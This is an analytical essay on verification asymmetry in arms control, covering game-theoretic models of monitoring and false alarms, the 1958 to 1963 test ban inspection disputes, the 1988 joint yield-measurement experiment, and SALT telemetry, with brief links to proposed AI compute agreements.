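# Verification asymmetry in arms control and AI agreements: when each party checks different things

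## Verification, and how the checking can be split between the parties

In January 2019, Russia offered to show American officials a missile that the United States said violated an arms treaty. In return, Russia asked to see launchers in Europe that it said also violated the treaty. The United States declined, and neither government convinced the other.

Verification asymmetry, a phrase with no fixed meaning in the literature, here means that each party to an agreement can check some parts of the other's compliance, but neither can confirm what the other says it has found. It differs from the old difficulty of proving a negative, such as showing that a hidden programme does not exist, because that difficulty can fall on one party alone. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* describes a different idea from machine learning, that some answers, such as a finished sudoku, are much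 easier to check than to find.

Rivals who agree to limit something will keep to the limits only while each believes that the other does. As Chayes (2021) points out in *Arms Control and Verification*, each party to a two-party treaty did its own verifying. Each government therefore gathered its own evidence, and no higher authority could settle disagreements about it. Treaties among many states more often give the task to an outside organisation, which helps to the extent that the parties trust it. The same difficulty arises in proposals for AI agreements, where the parties would mostly need to check compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems.

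### Monitoring and judging

Monitoring is collecting information about what a party does, and verification is judging from that information whether the party complies. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and VERTIC, a London verification centre, uses "verification" for both, as is common. Separating the two makes it easier to see where two honest governments can disagree.

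*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf 2011), a report for the US Congress, describes the steps of verification. The treaty's text defines what the parties may do. Sensors and inspectors collect data. Analysts sort the data, compare sources and produce a picture that is always unclear in some places. Political leaders then decide whether the picture amounts to a violation and, if so, whether to complain, change their own forces or leave the treaty. Woolf calls the decision about compliance essentially political rather than technical.

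A gap at the start of that chain undermines every later step. Woolf's example is the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each. The treaty did not define which warheads counted. Each side announced its own number, and neither could confirm the other's, even though an older treaty still let them inspect each other and exchange data.

How sure a government has to be is also a matter of judgement. American officials in the 1970s called a treaty adequately verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to offset it. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, which would also detect lesser violations, because even these might call for a political response. Woolf finds that the two standards were much alike in practice once officials had to defend a treaty before the Senate.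 *The politics of verification*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, treats adequacy and trust as subjective notions that are central to the problem and that technology can do little to settle.

National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors, which watch another state without entering it. A state would run them with or without a treaty, since they supply ordinary military intelligence. The American-Soviet treaties of the 1970s added a promise not to interfere with the other side's sensors or hide things from them. The negotiators left the term vague. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* describes some benefit in this, because it avoided a long dispute over details and left room for new technology. The drawback is that the promise does not protect a sensor that one party does not recognise as legitimate.

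An on-site inspection is a visit by the other party or an international body to a facility that the agreement covers. The host is the party whose facility or equipment the inspector examines. Papers on AI call the host the prover and the inspector the verifier. Inspections happen only if a treaty grants them, and they are usually mutual. UNIDIR and VERTIC note that a state that wants deep access to its rival must expect to grant equally deep access in return.

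Managed access is inspection under agreed limits, such as covered equipment or restricted rooms, that protect unrelated secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) describe a similar arrangement from the talks on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles from the same factory.

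### Five ways the checking can split

The parties may have different instruments. One may watch the other by satellite, while the second relies on agents and newspapers. Even parties with the same instruments can learn different amounts, because one side's forces may be harder to observe. A satellite can count missiles in fixed silos, but it can lose track of a smaller missile on a mobile launcher that moves at night. If one side keeps its missiles in silos and the other keeps them on trucks, the side with the trucks can count the other's missiles more accurately.

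Access can also differ between the parties. An open society reveals a lot about itself without inspections, and American officials during the Cold War believed this put them at a disadvantage to the closed Soviet Union. According to Coe and Vaynman, that belief led the United States to favour inspections and the Soviet Union to resist them. Access also varies between sites. A host may let inspectors into a declared plant but not a nearby military base, so they can be nearly certain about the plant while still having to guess about the base.

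A party may also hold evidence that it cannot show. An intercepted telephone call may prove a violation but also tell the violator which line to stop using. Coe and Vaynman cite work by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on this dilemma: a state that discloses proof of cheating may lose its ability to detect the next case, or may weaken other states' reasons to comply. But if the accuser shows no evidence, the accused party can hardly tell whether it is sincere or looking for a pretext.

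The parties also check different things when their obligations differ in kind. One side gives up a weapons programme, and in return the other lifts sanctions or gives up a plan to attack. An inspector can count machines in a hall, but there is no site to inspect for a promise not to overthrow a government.

Finally, both parties may have to rely on a measuring device that only one of them trusts. The inspector may worry that a device built by the host would indicate compliance whatever it measured, while the host may worry that a device built by the inspector would record more than it should. Both concerns can be reasonable, and a test thorough enough to satisfy one side may expose what the other wants to protect.

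### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman explain that a state that is complying may still refuse to prove it, because the access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets and so weaken the state. They call this the transparency-security trade-off.

In their model a state B may arm in secret, and a state A may respond with an attack, with sanctions or by arming in turn. B can stay closed, so that A has only its own intelligence to go on, or it can open itself to monitoring. In each period B may pay a cost k to invest in arms, and the investment succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes obvious to everyone. If the investment fails, A still detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B is open. A deal in which A rewards B for not arming can deter B from secret cheating if

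δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here δ is the weight the players put on the next period, S is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides the costs of arms and conflict, and G is B's gain from having armed, compared with being caught and punished. The left side is the reward B stands to lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is B's temptation to arm.

If A's own intelligence already makes τ large enough, the deal needs no inspections. Coe and Vaynman give the interwar naval treaties as an example. Large warships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new battleship before long. The treaties did not provide for inspections, yet they restrained the building of large warships for over a decade, while the powers failed to agree on any limits for aircraft or armies.

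Otherwise B has to open up to monitoring, and the deal must meet a second requirement. What A learns must not improve its prospects in a conflict so much that A would do better to break the deal and use that information. B must therefore be open enough for A to detect cheating, but not so open that it endangers its own safety. A deal is possible only if some level of openness meets both requirements.

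Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring revealed only whether the other side was complying, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat and however slow A's response. With perfect monitoring, A would see any cheating at once and react exactly as it would have without a deal. Signing therefore leaves A no worse off militarily, and both sides save the cost of the arms.

Their starkest case is Iraq between the Gulf War and the 2003 invasion. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and the United States could not confirm the suspension from outside. Inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide serious weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office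 protected him. The United States was meanwhile helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had no way to check whether an inspector was also a spy. It obstructed visits to the palaces and the Security Office, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

A state may also resist inspections to hide a shortage of weapons. Britain did so in the 1930s partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", which Britain wanted to hide from the French because it would have shown them how little a British guarantee against German attack was worth.

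Coe and Vaynman's model is limited by three assumptions. First, only B can arm, though they show in an online appendix that the main results still hold when both states can. Second, there are no false alarms, meaning that a complying party never appears to be cheating. They note that with a modest rate of false alarms the results would still hold, but deals would be harder to sustain. Third, both states see the same signal, so they never disagree about what the monitoring found. The third assumption matters most here, because verification asymmetry describes what happens when the states see different signals.

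The history is also weaker evidence than the algebra. To measure how severe the trade-off was, a historian has to rely on what officials said about inspections while they were deciding whether they wanted a treaty. In the INF talks, both governments came to regard inspections as tolerable during the same round in which they reached agreement. Moscow's view changed partly because the political leadership decided that its generals were protecting bureaucratic excess and incompetence more than military power. One could explain that change mainly by domestic politics, with the trade-off as a secondary cause. Jane Vaynman's later work gives politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary of her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty from a change of leaders or from social unrest can itself make arms control possible.

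Coe and Vaynman see some ways to ease the trade-off. A third-party monitor could inspect the host and report only whether it complies. The host would have to believe that its rival had not infiltrated the monitor, and the rival would have to believe that the monitor would report any cheating it found. Better sensors could also let a state check compliance without asking for entry.

Daley (2026) is less hopeful about sensors in *Proving the Negative*. He considers a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China on AI training, and argues that the analysis used to detect a forbidden training run can also reveal other information from harmless-looking records, such as how a laboratory paces its experiments or how reliable a country's chip supply is. This can happen years later, using stored data. The host then shares less, which leaves the inspector less certain. Domestic opponents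 of the agreement cite that uncertainty to demand more access, which worries the host further. Daley offers no measurements of this loop, but it doesn't seem specific to AI.

The verification loop should be tightest where forbidden and permitted work look alike. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how a technology's civilian uses affect the prospects for controlling its military uses. Daley borrows their contrast between a missile silo, which is hard to mistake for anything else, and a fermenter, which may hold beer, vaccine or a biological weapon.

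### A repeated game with unequal detection

In Coe and Vaynman's main model, only A checks. A small game shows what changes when both parties check and one checks better. A and B renew an agreement every round. While both comply, each gets 3 a round. If the agreement breaks down, each gets 1 a round from then on. A party that cheats gets an extra 4 in that round. The discount factor is 0.8, meaning each party values the next round at 0.8 of the present one, the round after at 0.64, and so on.

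Breakdown costs each party 2 a round, starting with the next:

2 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …) = 2 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 8

A party that cheats gains 4 but loses 8 if it is caught. If the other side detects cheating with probability p, the expected loss is 8p, so a party expects to gain from cheating only when p is below 0.5.

Now suppose A detects B's cheating with probability 0.8, while B detects A's with probability 0.3. B faces an expected loss of 6.4 and complies. A faces an expected loss of only 2.4 and cheats, so the agreement fails. It would hold if each party detected cheating at the average rate of 0.55, which is well above the threshold, but it fails here because the lower rate is below the threshold. Giving A better satellites would not help, because A already detects cheating often enough to deter B.

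Even with B's poor ability to detect cheating, the agreement would hold if its terms cut A's gain from cheating to 2.4 or less, or if A cared more about the future (a discount factor of 0.87 would be enough). The game favors the agreement by assuming that the injured party can always react in the next round. In models of a pause in AI development, cheating may pay off before anyone reacts, so the response window becomes the most important variable.

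False alarms can end an agreement early even when nobody cheats. Suppose each party's monitoring raises a false alarm in 5% of rounds when the other party is complying, and any alarm ends the agreement for good. Two honest parties then get through a round without an alarm with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so their agreement lasts about ten rounds on average.

A 5% false alarm rate lowers the expected loss from cheating in two ways. First, it reduces how much more a live agreement is worth to each party than breakdown, from 10 (the 8 above is that 10, discounted by one round) to 2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.9025), or about 7.2. Second, it reduces how much complying improves the agreement's chance of surviving the round. That chance is 0.9025 if a party complies and 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 if it cheats, a difference of 0.7125, compared with 0.8 without false alarms. The expected loss from cheating is therefore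 0.8 × 0.7125 × 7.2, or about 4.1, slightly more than the gain of 4. Deterrence fails once the false alarm rate passes about 5.3%, and at 6% the expected loss is about 3.8.

| B detects A's cheating | A detects B's cheating | False alarms, each side | A's expected loss | B's expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | none | 4.4 | 4.4 | holds |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | none | 2.4 | 6.4 | A cheats |
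| 0.8 | 0.8 | none | 6.4 | 6.4 | holds |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 5% | 4.1 | 4.1 | barely holds |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 6% | 3.8 | 3.8 | both cheat |

Ending an agreement permanently over a single alarm is harsh, but there is very little room for leniency in this example. At a false alarm rate of 5%, if each side let one alarm in ten pass at random, the expected loss from cheating would fall to about 3.8 and the agreement would collapse anyway. These numbers are only an illustration, and other payoffs could allow more leniency.

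### When the alarms are private

In that game both parties know when an alarm has sounded. Suppose instead that only the party whose sensors raised the alarm knows about it. A gets an alarm and, in good faith, stops complying. B has complied and doesn't know about the alarm, so it sees an unprovoked breach and retaliates. An onlooker who sees only the two breaches will probably blame A.

A subtler problem arises before anyone retaliates. Bhaskar and van Damme (1997), in *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring*, explain it with two traders, one of whom supplies lychees and the other mangoes. Each can send good fruit or cheaper, poor fruit, and good fruit sometimes spoils on the way. Only the recipient sees what arrives. The two trade for two seasons. In the second season neither will send good fruit, because no later trade depends on it, but they can either trade poor fruit, which is tolerable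 for both, or stay at home, which is worse for both.

A plan to send good fruit in the first season, and to stay home in the second if bad fruit arrived, would work if both traders could see both deliveries. It fails when each trader sees only the delivery they receive. A trader who receives bad fruit and believes the partner is following the plan has to conclude that the fruit spoiled in transit. The partner has almost certainly received good fruit and will come to trade next season, so the trader does best to come too and ignore the bad crate. But if both traders are going to ignore bad crates, neither has a reason to send good fruit.

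In the game above, a party detects cheating with probability 0.8 and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. If it initially put the chance that the other side was cheating at 10%, an alarm raises that to 64%. If it started at 1%, an alarm raises it only to about 14%, and if it started at zero, it stays at zero. The more firmly a party expects compliance, the more reason it has to dismiss an alarm, and a rival that knows this has what *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* (2021) calls a "license to defect".

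Game theorists' standard repair is to let each player cheat some of the time, so that an alarm is again evidence of cheating. Bhaskar and van Damme call it Orwellian that cooperation should require defection. In their two-season trade, the resulting loss does not disappear even as spoilage becomes very rare, unless the traders can also coordinate on some random public event. A government seems unlikely to present its parliament with a treaty that relies on occasional cheating.

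Having the parties talk to each other is the more natural solution. Matsushima and Kandori (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, study a cartel whose members may secretly cut prices. Each firm sees its own sales but not its rivals' prices, and sales also vary by chance, so a firm with low sales may suspect a price cut while the others suspect nothing. Matsushima and Kandori construct equilibria in which the firms voluntarily report what they have observed, and they prove folk theorems, which show that patient enough players can sustain a wide range of cooperative outcomes. Once the reports are public, everyone knows when a punishment is due and what it is for.

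The reports have to be honest, but Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, finds this difficult to achieve because a player does not want to trigger a sanction that will hurt it too. In the game above, a party whose report ends the agreement cuts its own income from 3 a round to 1. Bhaskar and van Damme's traders have the same problem. Even if they can telephone each other, the one with the bad crate will not complain, because then both would stay at home. Their argument extends to any fixed number of seasons, which is a problem for an agreement with a known end date.

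Compte avoids the difficulty when there are at least three players, because the group can then detect cheating without a report from everyone. *Folk Theorem with Communication* (Obara, 2005) explains how such schemes work. A payment between two players depends on what the other players report, so neither of the two gains or loses from its own report. With only two parties, there is no one else to report, and Compte does not obtain a similar theorem, though he shows that the players can almost always come close to an efficient outcome.

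Delaying the exchange of observations also helps. In Compte's scheme the players store their observations over many rounds and release them together, which allows a better statistical test and deters cheating with less loss to the players. As Obara explains, the scheme must assume that each player learns nothing in the meantime about what the other has observed, because a player who realised halfway through that punishment was unlikely would start to cheat.

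Obara's own theorem covers two players by assuming roughly the reverse. If the two sides' observations are related, a false report will look odd beside the other side's report, and the scheme can punish the mismatch. In *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, Awaya and Krishna (2019) likewise rely on cross-checking messages that do not themselves change anyone's payoff and that nobody can verify directly. Their result requires the two sides' signals to agree closely while both cooperate and less closely when somebody cheats. They show that communication does not help if cheating makes the signals agree more.

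Sugaya (2011) proved that cooperation is generically possible without communication when players have almost unlimited patience and each can receive enough different signals. Awaya and Krishna instead hold patience fixed and identify conditions under which players who communicate can do better than players who do not.

Rival states meet these conditions poorly. There are usually only two of them, and A's satellites watch B while B's agents watch A, so an honest report from one can't be used to check a report from the other. A state may be unable to release what it knows on any schedule. In the economists' models, an accuser always suffers from its own accusation, but a government that has tired of a treaty may be glad to make one, and its rival knows that. An inspectorate that both sides trust can serve as Compte's third player. A sensor that both sides read at the same time replaces two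 private alarms with a public one, though a public alarm can still be false.

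## The nuclear test bans: inspections, seismographs and a joint measurement in 1988

Any country with a seismograph can record the shaking from an underground nuclear explosion, so a seismograph is nearly a sensor that both sides share. Yet when American and Soviet scientists met in Geneva in 1959 to discuss the same seismic records, they disagreed along national lines about what the records showed.

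### Why seismographs were not enough

Earthquakes are far more common than nuclear tests. A large explosion stands out, but a small one may look much like a small earthquake at a distant station. In the summer of 1958, experts from four Western and four Eastern countries held 30 sessions in Geneva on how a monitoring network could deal with this problem. Barth (1998) points out in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that they had evidence from only one underground explosion, an American test the year before with a yield of 1.7 kilotons, the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT. The experts still agreed that a workable control system was feasible, and negotiations on a ban on all tests opened that October.

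The United States then completed another test series, which included five underground explosions with useful seismic records. American seismologists concluded that small explosions were harder to detect and identify than the experts had thought. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data, but in November 1959 they sent their scientists back to Geneva. There the two sides drew different lines through the data. With M for seismic magnitude and Y for the yield in kilotons, the lines were

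American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a 1-kiloton explosion the logarithm is zero, so the magnitude is 3.65 on the American line and 4.2 on the Soviet one. Small earthquakes are much more common than larger ones, so this half-magnitude difference greatly changed the number of earthquakes that such a test could be mistaken for. The Americans counted 25,000 a year, and the final Soviet report gave 3,000. The lines cross at about 45 kilotons, so the two sides disagreed mostly about small tests.

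The Soviet scientists drew their line partly by leaving out readings they thought unreliable, including all those from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion. The American mathematician John Tukey accused them of distorting the numbers. The Americans also presented a theory that a tester could muffle an explosion's signal. The physicist Hans Bethe defended it, although he was an outspoken supporter of arms control and the theory complicated the case for a test ban. The Soviet side dismissed it as speculation. Barth finds no sign in the records that the Soviet scientists doubted their own case or that the Americans were told to exaggerate disagreement. Both sides had the same signal, which would rule out a dispute in Coe and Vaynman's model, but the signal was uncertain enough to support two interpretations.

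The United States wanted to send a team to inspect the site of any ambiguous event. The Soviet Union held that instruments outside a country's borders were sufficient, according to ADST (2016), an American association that records diplomats' recollections. Soviet officials had some grounds for seeing inspectors as probable spies, an instance of the transparency-security trade-off. In 1955 President Eisenhower had proposed that each country open its skies to the other's reconnaissance aircraft. SIPRI notes that the United States then had the weapons for a nuclear attack on Soviet forces but lacked accurate information about its targets, which the flights would have supplied.

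Washington wanted a control system before it committed itself to a ban, while Moscow wanted the commitment first. The Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin compared the American approach to arguing about how to store a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods.

### Three inspections or seven

The Soviet Union first offered three inspections a year in July 1960, but in November 1961 it went back to rejecting all inspections. The American figure then stood between 12 and 20. *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963) reproduces a letter in which the chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, explained that this range came from a ratio of one inspection for every five events that seismographs could not identify. Soviet scientists had estimated at most 60 such events a year on their territory, which gave 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were more, and 100 events would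 give 20. Research on detection then allowed the United States to lower its figure to between eight and ten in November 1962, and to seven in February 1963.

The Soviet figure of two or three inspections a year was not derived this way. According to the note published with Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Khrushchev told Kennedy in January 1963 that he still thought inspection unnecessary and was offering that number only for the sake of agreement.

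Khrushchev had renewed the offer in December 1962, believing that Washington would accept it. He wrote that Dean had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean insisted that he had said "emphatically no" to two or three. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, recount another conversation, in which Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, privately urged a Soviet scientist to get Moscow to accept a small number again so that the United States could lower its own. Soviet delegates later said that Wiesner had spoken of two or three, and American delegates never denied it. By his own account, Khrushchev had persuaded his Council of Ministers to approve three inspections and felt betrayed when the Americans asked for more.

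A rough calculation shows how much the gap between three and seven inspections a year could have mattered. Suppose 60 unidentified events occur in a year and the inspectors choose among them at random. If one of the 60 is a secret test, three inspections have a 5% chance of reaching it and seven have about a 12% chance. Neither would deter a government that badly wanted a single test. The gap matters more if ten of the 60 are tests, because three inspections then have a 43% chance of reaching at least one and seven have a 74% chance.

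Actual inspectors would do better than chance, because intelligence would guide their choice, but they might visit the right place and still find nothing. American scientists told Congress in 1963 that inspections had some chance of identifying an explosion, but they couldn't say how large. William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that a government would have to save one or two inspections until the end of the year, so a quota of three would leave it only one for most of the year.

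The American offer of seven inspections came with terms that were an early form of managed access. The inspecting side would supply the team's leader and more than half of its technical staff, and the team would have six weeks to search at most 500 square kilometres. The host would fly the team to the site in its own aircraft, by a route it chose. Khrushchev had asked for screened windows and a ban on cameras, and Kennedy was willing to accept any reasonable precaution on the journey.

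Soviet delegates would not discuss these details until the West accepted their number. According to a State Department memorandum of 16 January 1963, Foster replied that a quota would be futile if other parts of the procedure could block the inspections. Jacobson and Stein suspect that the real disagreement was much broader than the numbers, so a compromise of five inspections probably would not have produced a treaty.

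Wiesner thought five inspections would be adequate, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was reportedly willing to settle for six. Republican congressman Craig Hosmer wanted to return to the 1958 terms, which he seems to have understood as 20 inspections. In April a newspaper report, preserved in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, described a new Western offer of a pooled quota, believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

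On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American envoy, Averell Harriman, that he would permit no inspections at all. The three governments settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside, and they signed it on 5 August. The inspection dispute explains why the Limited Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests, but it explains less well why Moscow signed when it did. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks records Harriman's theory that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, regards the treaty as partly a failure because it made underground tests routine.

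### Two ways to measure a yield

In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismographs all over the world can detect an explosion of that size and distinguish it from an earthquake, but estimating its yield was difficult.

The fullest account of the dispute that followed is Van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993). Van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists, and Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had installed its own seismographs around the Soviet test site. They clearly favour a complete test ban, so their claims about measurement deserve more confidence than their claims about officials' motives.

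The Soviet Union preferred to rely on seismic records. Stations measure the height of the first waves to arrive, called P waves, which travel through the body of the earth. Analysts average the readings into a magnitude M and convert it to a yield Y with a formula of the form

M = A + B log Y + correction

Seismologists take the constants A and B from explosions whose yields they know. The correction allows for differences in the rock. The upper mantle under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the signal, while the rock under the Soviet sites lets more of it through, so a Soviet explosion looks larger than a Nevada explosion of the same yield. American scientists had seen the same effect when they applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska in 1965 and got an estimate of 300 kilotons.

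In 1976 the US Air Force began to report Soviet tests well above the 150-kiloton limit. Its scientific panel conceded the next year that the estimates needed a correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. This raised the risk of false alarms. From 1981 until 1990 American governments repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still came out above the limit, but all were within the scatter expected if every test had complied.

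Moscow knew its own yields. When the treaty was ratified, each side was to give the other the yields of two tests for each distinct area of its test sites, so that the other could calibrate its formula. But the Senate did not ratify the treaty, partly because some senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields well enough. The two sides did not exchange yield data, which would have eased those doubts, until June 1988.

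American officials described seismic estimates as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that about 95% of the readings from a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A 300-kiloton test would produce a reading of 150 or less only about once in 40 times, but a Pentagon witness told Congress that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might, with 95% probability, have been as large as 300. A government planning to cheat also could not choose the direction of the error, and its 200-kiloton test might just as easily be estimated at 250.

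Other seismic waves can narrow the range. If analysts combine Z methods that each have an uncertainty factor K and independent errors, the combined factor is

F = e^(ln K / √Z)

Averaging three yield estimates, each uncertain by a factor of two, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5 if their errors are independent. Averaging doesn't remove the error from a wrong correction, because that shifts every reading in the same direction. Fixing that error requires data from explosions whose yields are known.

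A study from an American weapons laboratory also suggests that a factor of two was too pessimistic for large tests at a familiar site. Garbin (1989), in *Statistical Analysis of Yield Calibration Curves at NTS*, found a typical deviation of a factor of 1.21 for Nevada explosions above 80 kilotons, or roughly 1.5 at the 95% level. Precision was worse for smaller tests.

The Reagan administration preferred CORRTEX, which measures the explosion at close range. A crew lowers an electrical cable into a hole drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the nuclear device. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and a recorder at the surface tracks the cable's length over a few thousandths of a second. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so analysts can work out the yield from the wave's speed if they know the properties of the rock.

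The administration gave CORRTEX an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that a one-metre error in the distance between the device and the cable changes the CORRTEX estimate by about 50 kilotons for a test near the limit.

| Method | Uncertainty factor | Readings from a 150-kiloton test | What the host gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
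| P waves, no calibration | 2 | 75 to 300 kt | Nothing beyond the signal itself |
| Three kinds of seismic wave combined | 1.5 | 100 to 225 kt | In practice, room for stations on its territory |
| CORRTEX | 1.3 | 115 to 195 kt | Access to the test site and details of how the device is placed |

The physicist F. K. Lamb describes methods of the CORRTEX type as more intrusive than seismic ones. Foreign technicians have to work beside a live nuclear test. To interpret the cable readings, they also need some information about the canister holding the device, because its contents and the device's position inside it affect the readings. Calibrating a seismic network requires the host to disclose the yields of some past tests, which are also secret, but seismic monitoring keeps foreigners away from the device. It can also detect unannounced tests, whereas CORRTEX works only if the host discloses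 the time and place of the explosion in advance.

In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismic measurement. Administration witnesses called the study flawed but produced no technical evidence when a House committee asked for it.

### The joint experiment of 1988

The two governments agreed to try out the measurements together. In August 1988 several dozen Soviet scientists came to the Nevada Test Site to watch the Americans measure an American explosion with CORRTEX, while Soviet seismographs recorded it from far away. In September the Americans took their CORRTEX cable to the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan.

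The Nevada results embarrassed the Americans. According to figures in the *Washington Post*, CORRTEX put the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that the seismographs, which American specialists had dismissed as unreliable, showed 140 kilotons and no violation. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a CORRTEX reading of 155 is compatible with a yield of about 119 to 202 kilotons, so the two measurements did not conflict. The American ambassador to the talks said the yield was clearly below the limit and neither side had a problem with it. Nobody treated the reading as a violation, because both governments knew how far off the instrument could be, although Washington had for years been less forgiving of similar readings from Soviet tests.

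The American government did not release the yield of the Semipalatinsk explosion or the yields that Moscow had given it for five earlier Soviet tests, so outsiders could not examine evidence that the two governments shared. A Soviet deputy foreign minister reportedly said that Moscow did not object to publication. When campaigners sued for the figures, the Department of Energy argued that the evidence of Soviet consent was hearsay, and that the department could not reveal what it knew of Moscow's position because the negotiations were confidential.

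Some independent evidence appeared in 1989, when a Soviet journal listed the yields of many past explosions. A seismic station in Norway had recorded Lg waves, which travel through the earth's crust, from four of them. Yield estimates from these recordings all agreed with the published figures to within 30%, the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX. The sample was small, but the signals were weak and had been recorded far from the explosions.

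The experiment showed that each side could let the other's specialists work at its test site, though not that the cable was the better instrument. Later proposals to exhibit Russia's disputed 9M729 missile followed this precedent. In 1990 the governments completed a new protocol that allowed both on-site and seismic measurement of larger tests, and the Senate unanimously consented to ratification on 25 September. By then the Cold War was ending, and the administration had already softened its charge of "likely" violations. The joint measurement probably made it easier to drop a dispute that both governments now found inconvenient.

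### Who decides what is adequate

Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist who worked in the US government's arms control bureau from 1998 to 2000, studied the test ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton in a book also called *The Politics of Verification*. She finds that the assumptions behind American verification policy shaped the debate at home in ways that hindered stable agreement. In Daley's summary of her argument, technical evidence limits the range of reasonable positions, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Some exploit the uncertainty by treating any conceivable way of cheating as proof that the treaty is unverifiable.

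The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit fits her argument well. The Nixon and Ford administrations knew about the factor of two and accepted it. They reasoned that a single test slightly over the limit would give the Soviet Union little military benefit, and that a series of them would show up in the readings. The Reagan administration had better seismology but declared it inadequate.

It did offer a military reason for the change. Soviet missiles of the 1980s carried smaller warheads than those of 1974, so a secret test of 300 to 450 kilotons would have been more useful. Van der Vink and Paine counter that designers had become better at extrapolating from small tests, which made large ones less important. Both points concern how much a violation would matter, which a seismograph cannot measure.

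There is also direct testimony that some officials used the uncertainty on purpose. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior arms control post in the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that opponents of a test ban in the government saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues. The cable was useless for policing a complete ban, so time spent discussing it delayed discussion of such a ban.

The 1963 talks fit this pattern less well. Politics certainly helped set the number of inspections the United States asked for, since officials with access to the same seismology wanted five, six or seven, and Senator Hubert Humphrey warned other delegations that the Senate would not ratify a treaty with three. But the American figure also fell as detection improved, as one would expect if officials were partly sincere in their technical argument. Seismology also largely determined which tests needed inspections, since nobody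 asked for a quota of visits to check for explosions in the atmosphere.

If what counts as adequate verification is a political choice, more research cannot settle it, but it can narrow the range of claims that politicians can make. The Geneva scientists of 1958 and 1959 had little chance to do this. They had data from only a handful of explosions, and negotiators were waiting for their answer, so every technical correction looked like a bargaining move.

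The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that began work in Geneva in 1976, spent two decades developing and testing monitoring methods. The negotiators of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, built on this work when they designed the treaty's verification system. Daley takes the Group as evidence that shared technical testing can come before political agreement, though he adds that it was slow and could rely on existing arms control institutions. Its work did not settle the politics of ratification. The National Security Archive noted that forty years after the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the United States and other major powers had yet to ratify the comprehensive one.

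## Strategic missile treaties: telemetry, factory gates and converted launchers

A country can scramble some of the most revealing signals from its missile tests, because they come from a radio its own engineers put on board, whereas it cannot stop an underground nuclear test from shaking the ground.

Telemetry is the data that a missile radios back during a test flight to show its designers how it is performing. Foreign antennas on land, at sea and in orbit can pick it up too. Analysts use it to measure a missile's throw-weight, roughly the payload it can carry, which the SALT II treaty of 1979 limited. SIPRI points out that the same data help them estimate the missile's accuracy, which the treaty did not limit but which military planners wanted to know. Telemetry could also show whether the Soviet Union was testing an anti-aircraft missile against ballistic missiles, which a 1972 treaty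 banned. That telemetry also revealed how well ordinary Soviet air defences worked.

### Encryption under SALT II

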